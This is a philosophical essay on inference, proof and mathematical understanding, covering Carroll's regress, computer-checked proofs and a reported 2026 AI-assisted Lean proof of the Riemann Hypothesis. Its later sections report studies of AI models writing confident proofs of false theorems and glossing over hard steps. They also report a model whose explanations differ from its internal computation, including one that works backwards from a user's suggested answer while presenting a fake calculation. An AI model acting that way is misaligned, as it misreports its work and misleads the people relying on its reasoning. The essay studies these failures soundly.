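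### Why the rule can't be one more premise

To believe a theorem on the strength of a proof, someone has to infer it from earlier lines. In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a short dialogue, "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", which shows how hard it is to say what inferring involves. The Tortoise accepts A and B below, and asks Achilles to make him accept Z:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
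- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

Achilles says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts that too, provided Achilles writes it down as a further premise, C. The Tortoise now accepts A, B and C, but not Z. Achilles says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the Tortoise has him write that down as D. Months later Achilles has written down about a thousand premises, and the Tortoise still hasn't accepted Z.

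Each premise after B is a logically true conditional, so the Tortoise collects logical truths without getting any closer to Z. To reach Z he has to apply a rule, not just accept a sentence that describes it. Similarly, a system that stores some axioms and the logical truth "if these axioms, then T" still has to apply a rule to derive T. A proof checker doesn't have this problem, because programmers build the rules into what the program does. Writing a rule into a language model's prompt, however, only gives the model another sentence that it still has to apply.

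Not every move from one thought to another is an inference, though. The philosopher Paul Boghossian describes a depressed man who thinks "I am having so much fun" and then, out of habit, thinks of all the suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second but doesn't serve as a premise for it. To exclude such cases, Boghossian proposed a requirement in 2014 that he called the taking condition:

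*To infer a conclusion, a thinker must take the premises to support it, and must draw it because of that.*

This may restart Carroll's regress. If taking the premises to support the conclusion means believing that they support it, this belief looks like Achilles's premise C. The thinker would then have to infer the conclusion from the premises and C, and that inference would require another such belief.

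Boghossian replied that the taking isn't a premise, because to infer is to follow a rule. But following a rule seems to involve noticing that the rule applies and working out what it requires, which is again an inference. He concluded that we may have to accept rule-following as something we can't explain in simpler terms. John Broome instead explained rule-following as a disposition to move from the premises to the conclusion, where the move seems right to the reasoner, though they may change their mind if they check it. Crispin Wright rejected the taking condition. He thought it enough that someone's reason for accepting the conclusion is that they accept the premises, which would allow young children to infer things without having any view about what supports what.

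Wright's proposal stops the regress, but it relies on the phrase "for the reason that", which already invokes the basing relation. It also leaves unexplained why, as Ulf Hlobil pointed out, it is very odd to say "it rained last night, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think that they are". Broome's account deals with both problems better than the others. If a reasoner would withdraw the conclusion on finding that the step was bad, they are treating the premises as support, and they don't need a further belief about support to do so.

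### Following the steps and seeing the whole

Someone could infer every line of a proof from earlier lines in this way and still miss how the proof works. Descartes discussed a version of this problem in his unfinished *Rules for the Direction of the Mind* (about 1628). Suppose you have worked out, one at a time, how A is related to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. You don't yet see how A is related to E, and you can work it out only if you remember all four relations. Descartes advised running through the chain repeatedly, until you pass from the first link to the last so quickly that you barely rely on memory and seem to see the whole at once.

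This helps with forgetting, but a student can recite a memorised proof quickly without understanding it. In *Mathematical Understanding* (2026), Avigad quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who better describes what is missing. According to Poincaré, most people want to know whether each step is correct and why the steps come in one order rather than another. If the steps look arbitrary, they don't think they have understood the proof.

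Avigad's own example is a theorem about numbers that are the sum of two squares, such as 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is also such a number, since it equals 7² + 4². The theorem is that this always happens. To prove it, suppose the two numbers are *a*² + *b*² and *c*² + *d*². Then:

1. Their product is *a*²*c*² + *b*²*d*² + *a*²*d*² + *b*²*c*².
2. Subtracting and adding 2*abcd* gives (*a*²*c*² − 2*abcd* + *b*²*d*²) + (*a*²*d*² + 2*abcd* + *b*²*c*²).
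3. This equals (*ac* − *bd*)² + (*ad* + *bc*)², which is a sum of two squares.

Anyone who remembers school algebra can check these lines in a minute and hold the whole proof in mind at once. A reader who does both has done everything Descartes recommended, but may still not see why anyone would think of subtracting and adding 2*abcd* in the second step.

A second proof answers this using numbers of the form *a* + *b*i, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and i is a square root of −1. The conjugate of *a* + *b*i is *a* − *b*i, and their product is *a*² + *b*², the norm of *a* + *b*i. So a sum of two squares is the same thing as a norm. The other square root of −1 is −i, and replacing i by −i throughout a correct calculation gives another correct calculation. The conjugate of a product is therefore the product of the conjugates, which means that the norm of a product is the product of the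 norms. So the product of two sums of two squares is also a sum of two squares.

The first proof came from multiplying *a* + *b*i by *c* + *d*i. The product is (*ac* − *bd*) + (*ad* + *bc*)i, and its two parts are the terms squared in the proof's last line. For example, multiplying 2 + i by 3 + 2i gives 4 + 7i, so 65 = 4² + 7².

A reader who has grasped the second proof can also use it to prove other theorems. If we replace i with a square root of −2, the norm becomes *a*² + 2*b*², and the same argument shows that the product of two numbers of this form also has this form. For example, 3 = 1² + 2 × 1² and 11 = 3² + 2 × 1², and their product is 33 = 1² + 2 × 4². Someone who has only checked the algebra in the first proof knows that its theorem is true, but would probably have to start again to find this one.

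### Understanding as a set of abilities

Avigad builds his account of mathematical understanding on differences like this. He describes knowledge as the definitions, theorems and proofs that someone has at a given time, and understanding as the abilities that let them use this knowledge and find more. Understanding a proof means being able to justify each step and also to discover the proof and others like it. If we ask a teacher what she means when she says that a student understands the concept of a group (a basic structure in algebra), she will probably mention things the student can do, such as recognising groups, giving examples and applying theorems about them.

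This account makes sense of how people handle proofs too long to run through at once. A mathematician splits a long proof into lemmas, which are smaller results with proofs of their own. Avigad compares this to assembling a machine in parts, with only a few components on the table at a time. Once we have proved a lemma, we can use it without thinking about its proof. Understanding the whole then means knowing what each lemma is for and being able to return to the proof of any of them, which is much more realistic than taking in a hundred pages at once.

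Avigad says a theory of understanding can set aside how people, computer algorithms, neural networks or whole communities implement these abilities. That makes it easier to compare people with machines, because we don't need to know whether a network's internal workings resemble a mind. But we may still have to look inside a system to apply his account. Avigad describes abilities as specifications of methods that can call on other methods, and he says his account is closer to theories about mental representations than to theories about behaviour. A memorised list of answers could match a student's behaviour on an exam without containing any such method.

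The account also leaves out basing. A student might be able to explain, adapt and teach the norm proof but believe the theorem only because her professor told her it was true. She understands the proof but hasn't grasped it in the full sense used here, which also requires accepting the theorem because of the proof. Ingrid was in the same position with her multiplication. Avigad starts from the "aha" moment that the second proof produces, but he explains its value by what a person can do afterwards and leaves the experience itself unexplained.

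### The four-colour theorem

Everything so far assumes that someone has gone through the proof. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, but nobody could check all of their proof by hand. They showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain one of a long list of configurations, and a computer took over a month to rule them all out. Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, simplify the computer's task to showing that four colours are enough for each of 1,834 graphs (networks of points and links).

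In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko argued that we know this theorem only empirically, as we know the results of an experiment. He thought we need the premise that carefully written programs reliably output true claims to get from the printout to the theorem. Pure reasoning can't establish that premise, because it is about a piece of equipment. Knowledge that depends on it therefore can't rest on reason alone, so it can't be a priori.

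Tyler Burge replied in 1998 with a comparison to memory. Halfway through a proof, a mathematician may wonder whether she has already proved a lemma, recall that she has, and carry on. If Tymoczko's argument worked for computers, it would seem to make her theorem empirical too, because she relied on her memory. But she infers the theorem from the reasoning she remembers, without using "my memory is reliable" as a premise, and mathematicians don't discuss their memories in their papers. Burge thinks we are entitled to trust memory in this way without first testing it, unless we have a reason to doubt it.

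He thinks the same is true of Appel and Haken's program because it does what they would have done, in the same way but faster. Duede and Davey call such a process mathematically transparent. At any moment, Appel and Haken could in principle have said which graph the computer was considering and how it was checking it. They would have lost their entitlement if they had learned that the machine was faulty, but they didn't need evidence that it was working to be entitled in the first place.

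The comparison with memory is weak in one respect, because the mathematician once did the reasoning she remembers, but nobody ever did the computer's. Transparency has to make up for this difference. Computers also go wrong in well-known ways, so a careful user often has a reason for doubt and has to rerun the program on another machine. On Burge's view, rerunning it removes the doubt without adding a premise to the proof. That distinction is reasonable, but the dispute with Tymoczko then matters less in practice, since both would want the program rerun.

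Even if Burge is right, nobody has grasped the whole proof. Avigad quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who thought the controversy over Appel and Haken's work showed that people want to understand a proof as well as know that the theorem is true. He thought it had little to do with doubts about whether the work was correct. We could have a priori warrant for all 1,834 cases and still not understand why four colours are always enough.

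### An opaque network and a transparent checker

Duede and Davey accept Burge's argument and ask whether it extends to neural networks. They imagine a mathematician who trains a network to tell whether a graph can be coloured with four colours. The network makes no mistakes on the new graphs she tests it on. She then gives it Appel and Haken's 1,834 graphs, and a minute later it has classified them all as four-colourable.

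She can see which graph the network is working on and can inspect its weights, but nobody can state the rules by which the weights turn a graph into an answer. So she can't treat the network as doing her reasoning for her. Its perfect record gives her strong inductive support for the theorem, as Ramanujan's record gave Hardy for Ramanujan's next claim. Duede and Davey don't think this support amounts to mathematical knowledge. Burge said something similar about a genius whose explanations nobody can follow.

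Most people who know Fermat's Last Theorem couldn't follow its proof, but their knowledge traces back to mathematicians who have followed it. The network's answer has no such source, so the comparison doesn't show that this requirement is too strict.

An opaque system can still give us something we can check. In the case Duede and Davey discuss, researchers used a language model to look for large cap sets. These are sets of lists of *n* digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. The model wrote programs to construct such sets, another program scored these attempts, and the model used earlier attempts to write new ones. It eventually found a cap set with 512 members for *n* = 8, where the previous record was 496. Mathematicians then verified the set themselves, so they know it exists regardless of how the model found it.

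For proofs too long for anyone to read, Duede and Davey suggest that the model write its proof in a formal language, so that a simple program can check it. This program goes through the proof as a patient person would. At any point we could say what it is doing, for example checking that the rule for conditionals applies at inference 15,435. If it finds no errors, we know a priori that there is a correct proof of the theorem, and therefore that the theorem is true. This warrant comes from the checker's output, not the model's. If the model outputs only a claim to have a proof and can't produce it, our support for the theorem is again inductive.

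This division of labour is persuasive, but it depends on whom the checker is transparent to. Unlike the programmers who wrote it, many mathematicians who use the checker can't say what it is doing at each step, and their position looks more like ordinary trust in experts. Such trust can still give them knowledge, but it isn't the extension of their own reasoning that Burge had in mind.

### A proof of seventeen million lines

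The problem arose in practice in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the primes are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, with no version for people to read. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, a machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he considered it unreadable.

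A day later, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes, volunteers had made four checks:

1. The formal statement is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, where experts had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not some altered version. Two independent tools compared the two.
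4. Each step is valid. Lean's own kernel accepted the proof, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

The fourth check uses one program to check another's work, which may seem circular. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Lean has had bugs, but that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in the others. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers also come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. By Duede and Davey's standard, people who understand these checks have about as good a warrant for the Riemann Hypothesis as a computer could give them.

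Nobody seems to have grasped the proof, including Alpöge, who released it. He wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. He said he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". He intends to understand the argument and write it up properly.

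The mathematician Terence Tao had foreseen such a case a few months earlier in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao 2026), an essay based on a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians. He says mathematicians want more than solutions when they try to solve problems. They want proofs to be verified, because people send them many wrong proofs of famous conjectures. They also want clear exposition, because a verified proof might be one that nobody understands. Finally, they want other mathematicians to absorb the result and work it into the theory that students learn. Tao thinks solving a hard problem used to be a good sign of progress on all these goals, but that AI may achieve some of them without the others.

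He proposes, as a rule of thumb, that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can show that they are able to give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it that properly credits its sources. He writes that a proof no human can properly explain "should be viewed as incomplete, even if it has been ...".

Tao is giving a rule for publication, based on what proofs are for. As a claim about warrant, it would be wrong, because if the checks are sound, the proof has no missing steps, and an explanation wouldn't make the theorem any truer. But mathematicians had long expected the Riemann Hypothesis to be true. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Tao said in March that such problems are prized partly because solving them should require a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between areas. A proof that nobody understands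 may contain the new idea, but nobody can use it yet, so Tao has good reason to call the proof incomplete in this sense.

The Lean and Mathlib communities seem to agree, since they ended their statement by looking forward to work that will explain the proof's new ideas. Weinreich (2026) goes much further than Tao, arguing in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* that AI tools bypass human understanding and that mathematicians shouldn't use them at all. *Epistemic Value of Proof* criticises the view at the other extreme, that correctness is the ultimate goal of proof. On that view, a system that can guarantee correctness is an ideal mathematician, and it is hard to explain why mathematicians often look for a second proof of a theorem.

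The talk Tao asks for has to be about the proof that the checker verified, and it is easy to explain a different proof by mistake. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about an earlier result that OpenAI announced on the equations of fluid flow. They argue that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written proof that came with it. If they are right, someone could understand the written proof and explain it well, but the verification would not support that argument.

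It also matters whether a proof is hard to grasp because it is deep or only because nobody has tidied it. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, points out that some formal proofs are readable, and that the designers of the proof languages Mizar and Isar aimed for this. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* describes a 49-page AI-written proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł says he has reduced to half a page. According to the same article, shortening a proof requires understanding it. That is surely true of Radziwiłł's half page, but a program can delete lemmas that a formal proof never uses, so a shorter file isn't always a sign of understanding. In late November, Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reported that one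 team had cut Alpöge's code to some 76,000 lines, which would be a large reduction by any method.

On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that readers using AI models told Vakil about problems in it within hours. Masullo may understand his argument far better than anyone understands Alpöge's, but if those problems are real and he can't fix them, he has no proof. Understanding an argument well doesn't guarantee that it is valid, so even a mathematician who understands her own proof has a reason to run a checker.

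### When one part writes the proof and another checks it

The people in these cases can get their warrant from the checker. But suppose a language model writes a formal proof of a theorem T, a checker accepts it, and no person ever looks at the result. Does any part of the machine have warrant for T?

The checker has gone through every step of the proof, but it doesn't believe T on any of the main accounts of belief. It returns "accepted" but can't use T to answer a question or plan anything, so it has no belief that a warrant could support.

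Whether the generator has warrant for T depends on how it produced the proof. Given enough time, a program that prints random strings of symbols will print a proof of T that the checker accepts. But the program has no reason to believe T, since nothing in how it works favors proofs over nonsense. At the other extreme, a model might write each line because it follows from earlier ones, as a careful mathematician does. If such a model has beliefs, it could have warrant for T before the checker runs.

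A model that makes many attempts and relies on a checker to find the good one is somewhere in between. If it is just as confident in its failed attempts as in the successful one, its confidence gives it little reason to believe T. However, training with the checker may have made the model reliable, in which case its record provides inductive support even for a proof that nobody has checked. Avigad notes that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write proofs in Lean by trial and error, with the checker's results as its signal of success.

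The pair is the best candidate for having warrant, but only if some part of the system believes T and does so because the checker accepted the proof. If the model learned from its training text that T is widely believed, and would answer "true" whatever the checker reported, then the pair is like Ingrid with the multiplication in her desk. One could test what the belief is based on by falsely telling the model that the checker had rejected the proof. If the model stopped relying on T until it had found the supposed error or run the checker again, that would be good evidence that it had based its belief on the check.

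Burge's argument might then apply to the model as it does to Appel and Haken. The model would be entitled to rely on the checker without first collecting evidence of its reliability, provided the checking was transparent to the model. A model that can state Lean's rules and verify any single step meets this condition at least as well as most human users of Lean. But if the model has learned only that theorems marked "accepted" tend to earn rewards, it treats the checker as an instrument with a good record, and its support for T is inductive.

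A generator and checker with a priori warrant for T might still not have grasped the proof. The checker verifies each inference without considering its purpose, and the generator may have found the proof by a long search with no overall plan. Nobody has followed the whole classification of the finite simple groups either, but mathematicians wrote each part and could explain its purpose. Avigad allows that a community can understand something that none of its members understands alone, so the same could be true of the generator and checker. By his standard, whether they understand the proof would depend on what they could do with it afterwards, such as identify the lemma that contains the main difficulty, or adapt the argument to a new case, as one can adapt the norm proof to numbers of the form *a*² + 2*b*².

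## Does a model that writes a correct proof grasp it?

When a mathematician writes a correct proof of a hard theorem, people seldom ask for further evidence that she understands it. In October 2026 OpenAI released a machine-written proof of a weaker form of the Riemann Hypothesis. Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, reports the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as saying that a human who had done this would have won a Fields Medal, no questions asked. A language model's proof does call for further evidence of understanding, because the model can arrive at it in ways that are hardly open to a person, such as making thousands of attempts or reworking a published argument that it has more or less memorised.

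### What models could prove by late 2026

Until recently, models were bad at writing correct proofs. In spring 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had experts grade models' proofs for that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (*Proof or Bluff?*). Gemini 2.5 Pro got about a quarter of the marks and every other model got less than 5 per cent. By July, The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reported that an experimental OpenAI model had solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that three former medallists had graded its proofs.

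Competition problems have known solutions and a familiar style. The First Proof project, which a group of mathematicians started in February 2026, uses problems from its contributors' own research. The contributors have solved them but haven't published the solutions, so no model can have read them. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second set of problems, each of which had a human proof of at most eight pages. Contributors first tried their problems on several leading models with a 30-minute limit, and the models solved none of the ten problems that went into the test. Each system then had one attempt at each problem, with no human help and 24 hours for the whole set.

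First Proof (2026) published the results of a third batch, with proofs of up to twelve pages, on 14 October. Two entrants had also taken part in the second batch: OpenAI's best available model and ProofCouncil, an academic team's program that calls several companies' models many times.

| | Correct, June | Correct, October | Cost, June | Cost, October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | $3,200 | $1,888 |
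| OpenAI model alone | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | $117 | $36 |

At least one system solved each of the ten October problems, if we ignore faults in citation and exposition. A system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, made major errors in every submission.

OpenAI's release was much larger. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, which The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes as 372 families of related results. A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42 per cent of the main results had a version that a proof checker could verify, so confidence in the rest still depends on someone reading the proof. The withdrawn manuscripts had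 no such version, as thezvi (2026) points out in *New Math from OpenAI*.

### Why a correct proof is weak evidence

Suppose each attempt a model makes at some theorem has a 2 per cent chance of being a correct proof. If it makes a hundred independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. But if the model can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones, it can only pick one at random, and it will pick a correct one 2 per cent of the time. So even when it has written a correct proof, it has no warrant for choosing that proof over its other attempts.

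A judge helps only if it almost never accepts a bad proof. Suppose the judge, which could be the same model on a second reading, accepts 90 per cent of correct proofs:

| Wrong proofs the judge accepts | Share of accepted proofs that are correct |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 95% |
| none | 100% |

Wrong attempts outnumber correct ones by 49 to 1, so even if a judge is right nine times out of ten, most of the proofs it accepts will be wrong. A proof checker is in the bottom row, which is why a model that works mostly by trial and error can still produce a library of correct theorems.

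The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the model's success rate on this theorem is 2 per cent. An average of 2 per cent over many theorems might mean that the model proves one theorem in fifty on every attempt and never proves the rest. In that case a hundred attempts are no better than one, and its successes are much better evidence that it understands something. Telling the two cases apart requires the results of repeated attempts at the same theorem, including the failures.

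Published successes rarely come with this information. Since OpenAI gave its model 4,000 problems and released 372 families of results, the model presumably failed at most of them. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites a report that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. That rules out the crudest kind of selection, running the model a hundred times and keeping the best answer. But each result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by a ChatGPT Pro model, which is long enough to make and abandon many attempts. It would help most to know what the model wrote about the problems it didn't solve. If it usually reported that it had no proof, it was telling good arguments from bad, but if it wrote equally confident papers about those problems, the quality of the released results is due more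 to whoever selected them.

*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) addresses part of this difficulty by drawing its problems at random from a collection of open conjectures by human mathematicians, so the failures count too. First Proof does the same on a small scale by fixing its ten problems in advance and taking one answer to each. For the third batch, it also began deducting marks for wrong answers to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no proof. The results on First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) page show that Anthropic's system, Siege, submitted nothing for several problems.

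### What expert readers found

A single correct answer is weak evidence of understanding, but a written proof contains hundreds of smaller things to assess. In First Proof's second batch, about thirty specialists graded 39 anonymous solutions, and at least two specialists read each one. The possible grades were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. The top two grades counted as passes, and seven of the ten problems got at least one passing solution.

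A pass meant that the referees judged a solution correct. The editors told them to give any correct and comprehensible solution at least "minor revisions", however bad its exposition. If a solution had a gap, a referee was to ask whether a mathematician in the field could obviously fill it, without anyone needing to check the repair. That rule is sensible for a journal, but it means that a solution could pass partly because of what its readers understood.

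The comments are more informative than the grades. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the solutions tended to cover routine steps in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest ones. Some relied on unstated "standard arguments" for a key claim, or cited papers that don't contain the claimed result. In one rejected solution, the referees constructed a counterexample to a central lemma.

Human authors also write "by standard arguments", and sometimes they are bluffing. But someone who understands a proof usually knows which step is hard, and the models' solutions gave the least justification at that step. The models may not have recognised the hard step, or they may have recognised it, had no argument for it, and learned that fluent text gets marks. Referees couldn't tell which, because they couldn't question the systems.

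One particularly odd solution that passed answered a question in computability theory. One of its referees judged it essentially flawless, with all the technical details correct. The same referee said that a passage in the middle, describing how the rest of the proof would go, was misleading at best and perhaps simply false, though nothing in the proof depended on it. A student who did this in an oral examination would worry the examiners, because she would get every step right while apparently misunderstanding her own plan.

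### Planted errors and false theorems

Anyone who accepts a theorem because of its proof ought to notice when the proof has gone wrong. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Ken Tsui tested whether language models do by inserting the same errors into solutions supplied by the user and into the model's own answers, which the model then had to continue. Fourteen open models, none of them trained for long written reasoning, failed on average to correct 64.5 per cent of the errors in their own text that they could correct in a user's. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, this rate fell by 89 per cent.

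So these models mostly had the knowledge needed to see the mistake but didn't apply it to what they had just written. Tsui's explanation is that people seldom leave both an error and its correction in a finished text, so models trained on such text learn to continue without correcting errors. Models trained with rewards for correct answers often write "wait" unprompted, and in his tests they showed this problem much less.

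A harder test is to ask for a proof of something false. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, in *BrokenMath* (2025), slightly altered 504 theorems and problems from recent competitions so that each was false but still looked plausible, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best of those tested, offered a proof 29 per cent of the time. Models did this more often when they couldn't solve the original problem.

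A correct proof of a false theorem is impossible, so in each of these cases the model wrote a proof with an error it should have been able to find. If it accepted theorems only because it had followed their proofs, it would have got stuck somewhere. The people who contributed a First Proof problem about a space built out of diagrams did get stuck. They had proved in an hour that the space had one convenient property, and then spent two or three hours trying to prove a stronger one. They too had believed something false, but when the proof wouldn't go through, they looked for a counterexample and found one at once.

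GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and later models may be less prone to this tendency, but it hadn't vanished by mid-2026. In the second batch of First Proof, a system based on Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the opposite of the correct answer to the computability question and submitted a "proof" of it, most of which checked a condition the argument didn't need.

The wording of a request also matters. OpenAI's prompt for its October results, as quoted by thezvi, included the sentence "Even if the problem is “open,” the intention is that you should resolve it". That is probably a good way to stop a model from giving up on a problem because it is famous. But it also puts the model under the same pressure as the *BrokenMath* prompts did. Successes under such a prompt are therefore better evidence of grasp if the model can be shown to refuse when the statement is false.

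### Defining a concept and then using it

A proof uses concepts, and a model can state what a concept means without being able to apply it. Someone who understands the definition of a group knows that the operation must be associative, meaning that moving the brackets doesn't change the result. A model might recite this and then offer the whole numbers under subtraction as an example of a group, although (5 − 3) − 1 is 1 and 5 − (3 − 1) is 3.

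Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) called this *Potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94 per cent of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to pick out instances of the concept, to produce one under some constraint, or to edit a text so that it became or stopped being one. The models failed at producing and editing about 40 per cent of the time. They were wrong a little over a quarter of the time when picking out instances, where guessing would be wrong half the time. In one example, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked, agreed that it didn't rhyme.

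The argument accompanying these figures is that we can examine a student with twenty questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and good questions are chosen to reveal those misunderstandings. A student who answers them all correctly has almost certainly understood. If a model can misunderstand in ways that no person would, it can give the same answers and have understood much less. The same applies to proofs. Kontorovich's remark about the medal is right about humans because hardly any human could write that proof without understanding it.

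The evidence is limited, since none of the seven models is recent and the concepts didn't come from proofs. People also don't always use the definitions they know. *Concept Image and Concept Definition in Mathematics* (Tall and Vinner, 1981) describes students who could state the definition of a limit or of a continuous function but answered questions from a mental picture that conflicted with it. A student may well say that a graph with a break in it can't be continuous, even when the break is only a point where the function isn't defined. Students' mistakes tend to follow from their mental pictures, so one can predict the next mistake from the last. GPT-4o's failure with the rhyme seems less human, because nobody has a wrong picture of rhyming that would lead to such a mistake.

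### Explaining a proof and carrying it elsewhere

*An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics* (Mejía-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues, 2012) divides the questions that test a student's understanding of a proof into those about single lines and those about the whole. A student may have to say what a term means, what kind of proof it is, or why one line follows from others. On the whole proof, she may have to summarise the main idea, split the proof into parts and explain how they fit together, run the argument on an example, or use its method to prove something else.

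Some of the problems in First Proof come close to requiring the last of these, though it wasn't designed as such a test. The geometer Richard Schwartz had recently settled the old question of how short a paper strip can be, relative to its width, and still be twisted into a Möbius band. For the benchmark, he restated the question for a different class of maps, which stretch and squeeze the strip instead of bending it smoothly, so that his published theorem no longer applied. A system would have to find its own proof, or see that his paper was relevant, understand its proofs and adapt them to the new maps.

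Three of the four systems solved the problem by adapting his proof, keeping the parts that still worked and replacing the rest. The fourth just cited his theorem, although the new maps don't meet its conditions. The systems therefore differed in what they could do with the same paper. One of the successful systems also found a construction out of six triangles that surprised the referees.

However, two of the three didn't cite the paper, and the third cited it only as background to another part. One followed it almost line by line in places and even used Schwartz's names for the points in his diagrams. Schwartz himself had predicted that a good graduate student who knew his solution could do the problem fairly quickly, while one who didn't might work for years. So the systems showed they could adapt a proof at about the level of a good student, but the result is no evidence that they could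 have found the idea themselves.

Another problem was to find the values of *p* for which a weighted sum of independent coin tosses, each landing heads with probability *p*, has heads of total weight at least *p* with probability at least *p*. ProofCouncil's entry proved that this holds for several families of values, one of them apparently new, using a criterion about colourings. After a trivial rescaling, this criterion is a case of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, a well-known conjecture about sums, which the entry didn't mention. If the system had made the connection, it could have used a published partial result to settle every value of *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. The mathematicians who set the problem thought this connection was the most important step in their own proof.

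Three referees judged the argument from ProofCouncil's system correct and new, so it would be harsh to say the system didn't understand it. But Poincaré's standard concerns why the steps come in this order and what they are for, and by that standard the system missed something its readers saw.

There is almost no evidence of this kind for Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Alpöge has since said that the figure of 250,000 pages was a joke, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at 60,000. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes Alpöge as saying of the code, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles". He suspects that much of it is unnecessary. Someone who fully understood the proof would presumably have left out the unnecessary code, though working to a deadline can also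 produce untidy work.

But one detail in Alpöge's announcement, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, suggests that Claude did follow the proof's strategy. The proof repeatedly applies a construction called a theta lift. Claude proposed that the number of lifts be the square root of the length of the sum under study, because each lift would play the role that multiplicity plays in an older proof of a related theorem. If Alpöge's account is accurate, Claude chose a step for what it would contribute to the whole proof, by analogy with another proof, which is hard to attribute to blind search. However, this is a single anecdote from an employee of the company that makes the model.

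Someone could ask Claude to explain the rest, but nobody yet understands the proof well enough to judge its explanation, so one that was fluent but wrong would be hard to catch. Tests of comprehension work best on proofs that people already understand.

### Are the written reasons the real ones?

Grasping a proof includes accepting the theorem because of the proof. We mostly judge whether a person does this by what they tell us about their reasons, but there is good evidence that we can't judge models this way.

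In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers without writing out the steps. They identified features in its activations and altered them to see what changed. For 36 + 59, one group of features estimated the answer as somewhere in the low nineties. Another produced the last digit from something like a memorised table of last digits, in which 6 and 9 give 5. Only 95 fits both results. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

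Both the school method and the method the model used are valid. The model's account correctly justified its answer but did not describe how it had reached it. Different pressures in training taught it to add and to explain addition, since the text it learned from is full of people explaining how to carry. The same table for last digits was active in other settings, such as when the model had to work out a year from other numbers in a text. This shows that it had a general skill rather than a stock of memorised sums, although it had no access to that skill when it described its own method.

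In that case, the model was explaining its answer afterwards. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it could at least be the reason for it. In another experiment in the same study, the researchers gave the model a calculation with a cosine it couldn't work out, along with an answer the user claimed to have reached. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation, but internally it had worked backwards from the suggested answer to a cosine value that would produce it. When the calculation contained an easy square root instead, the model actually computed it.

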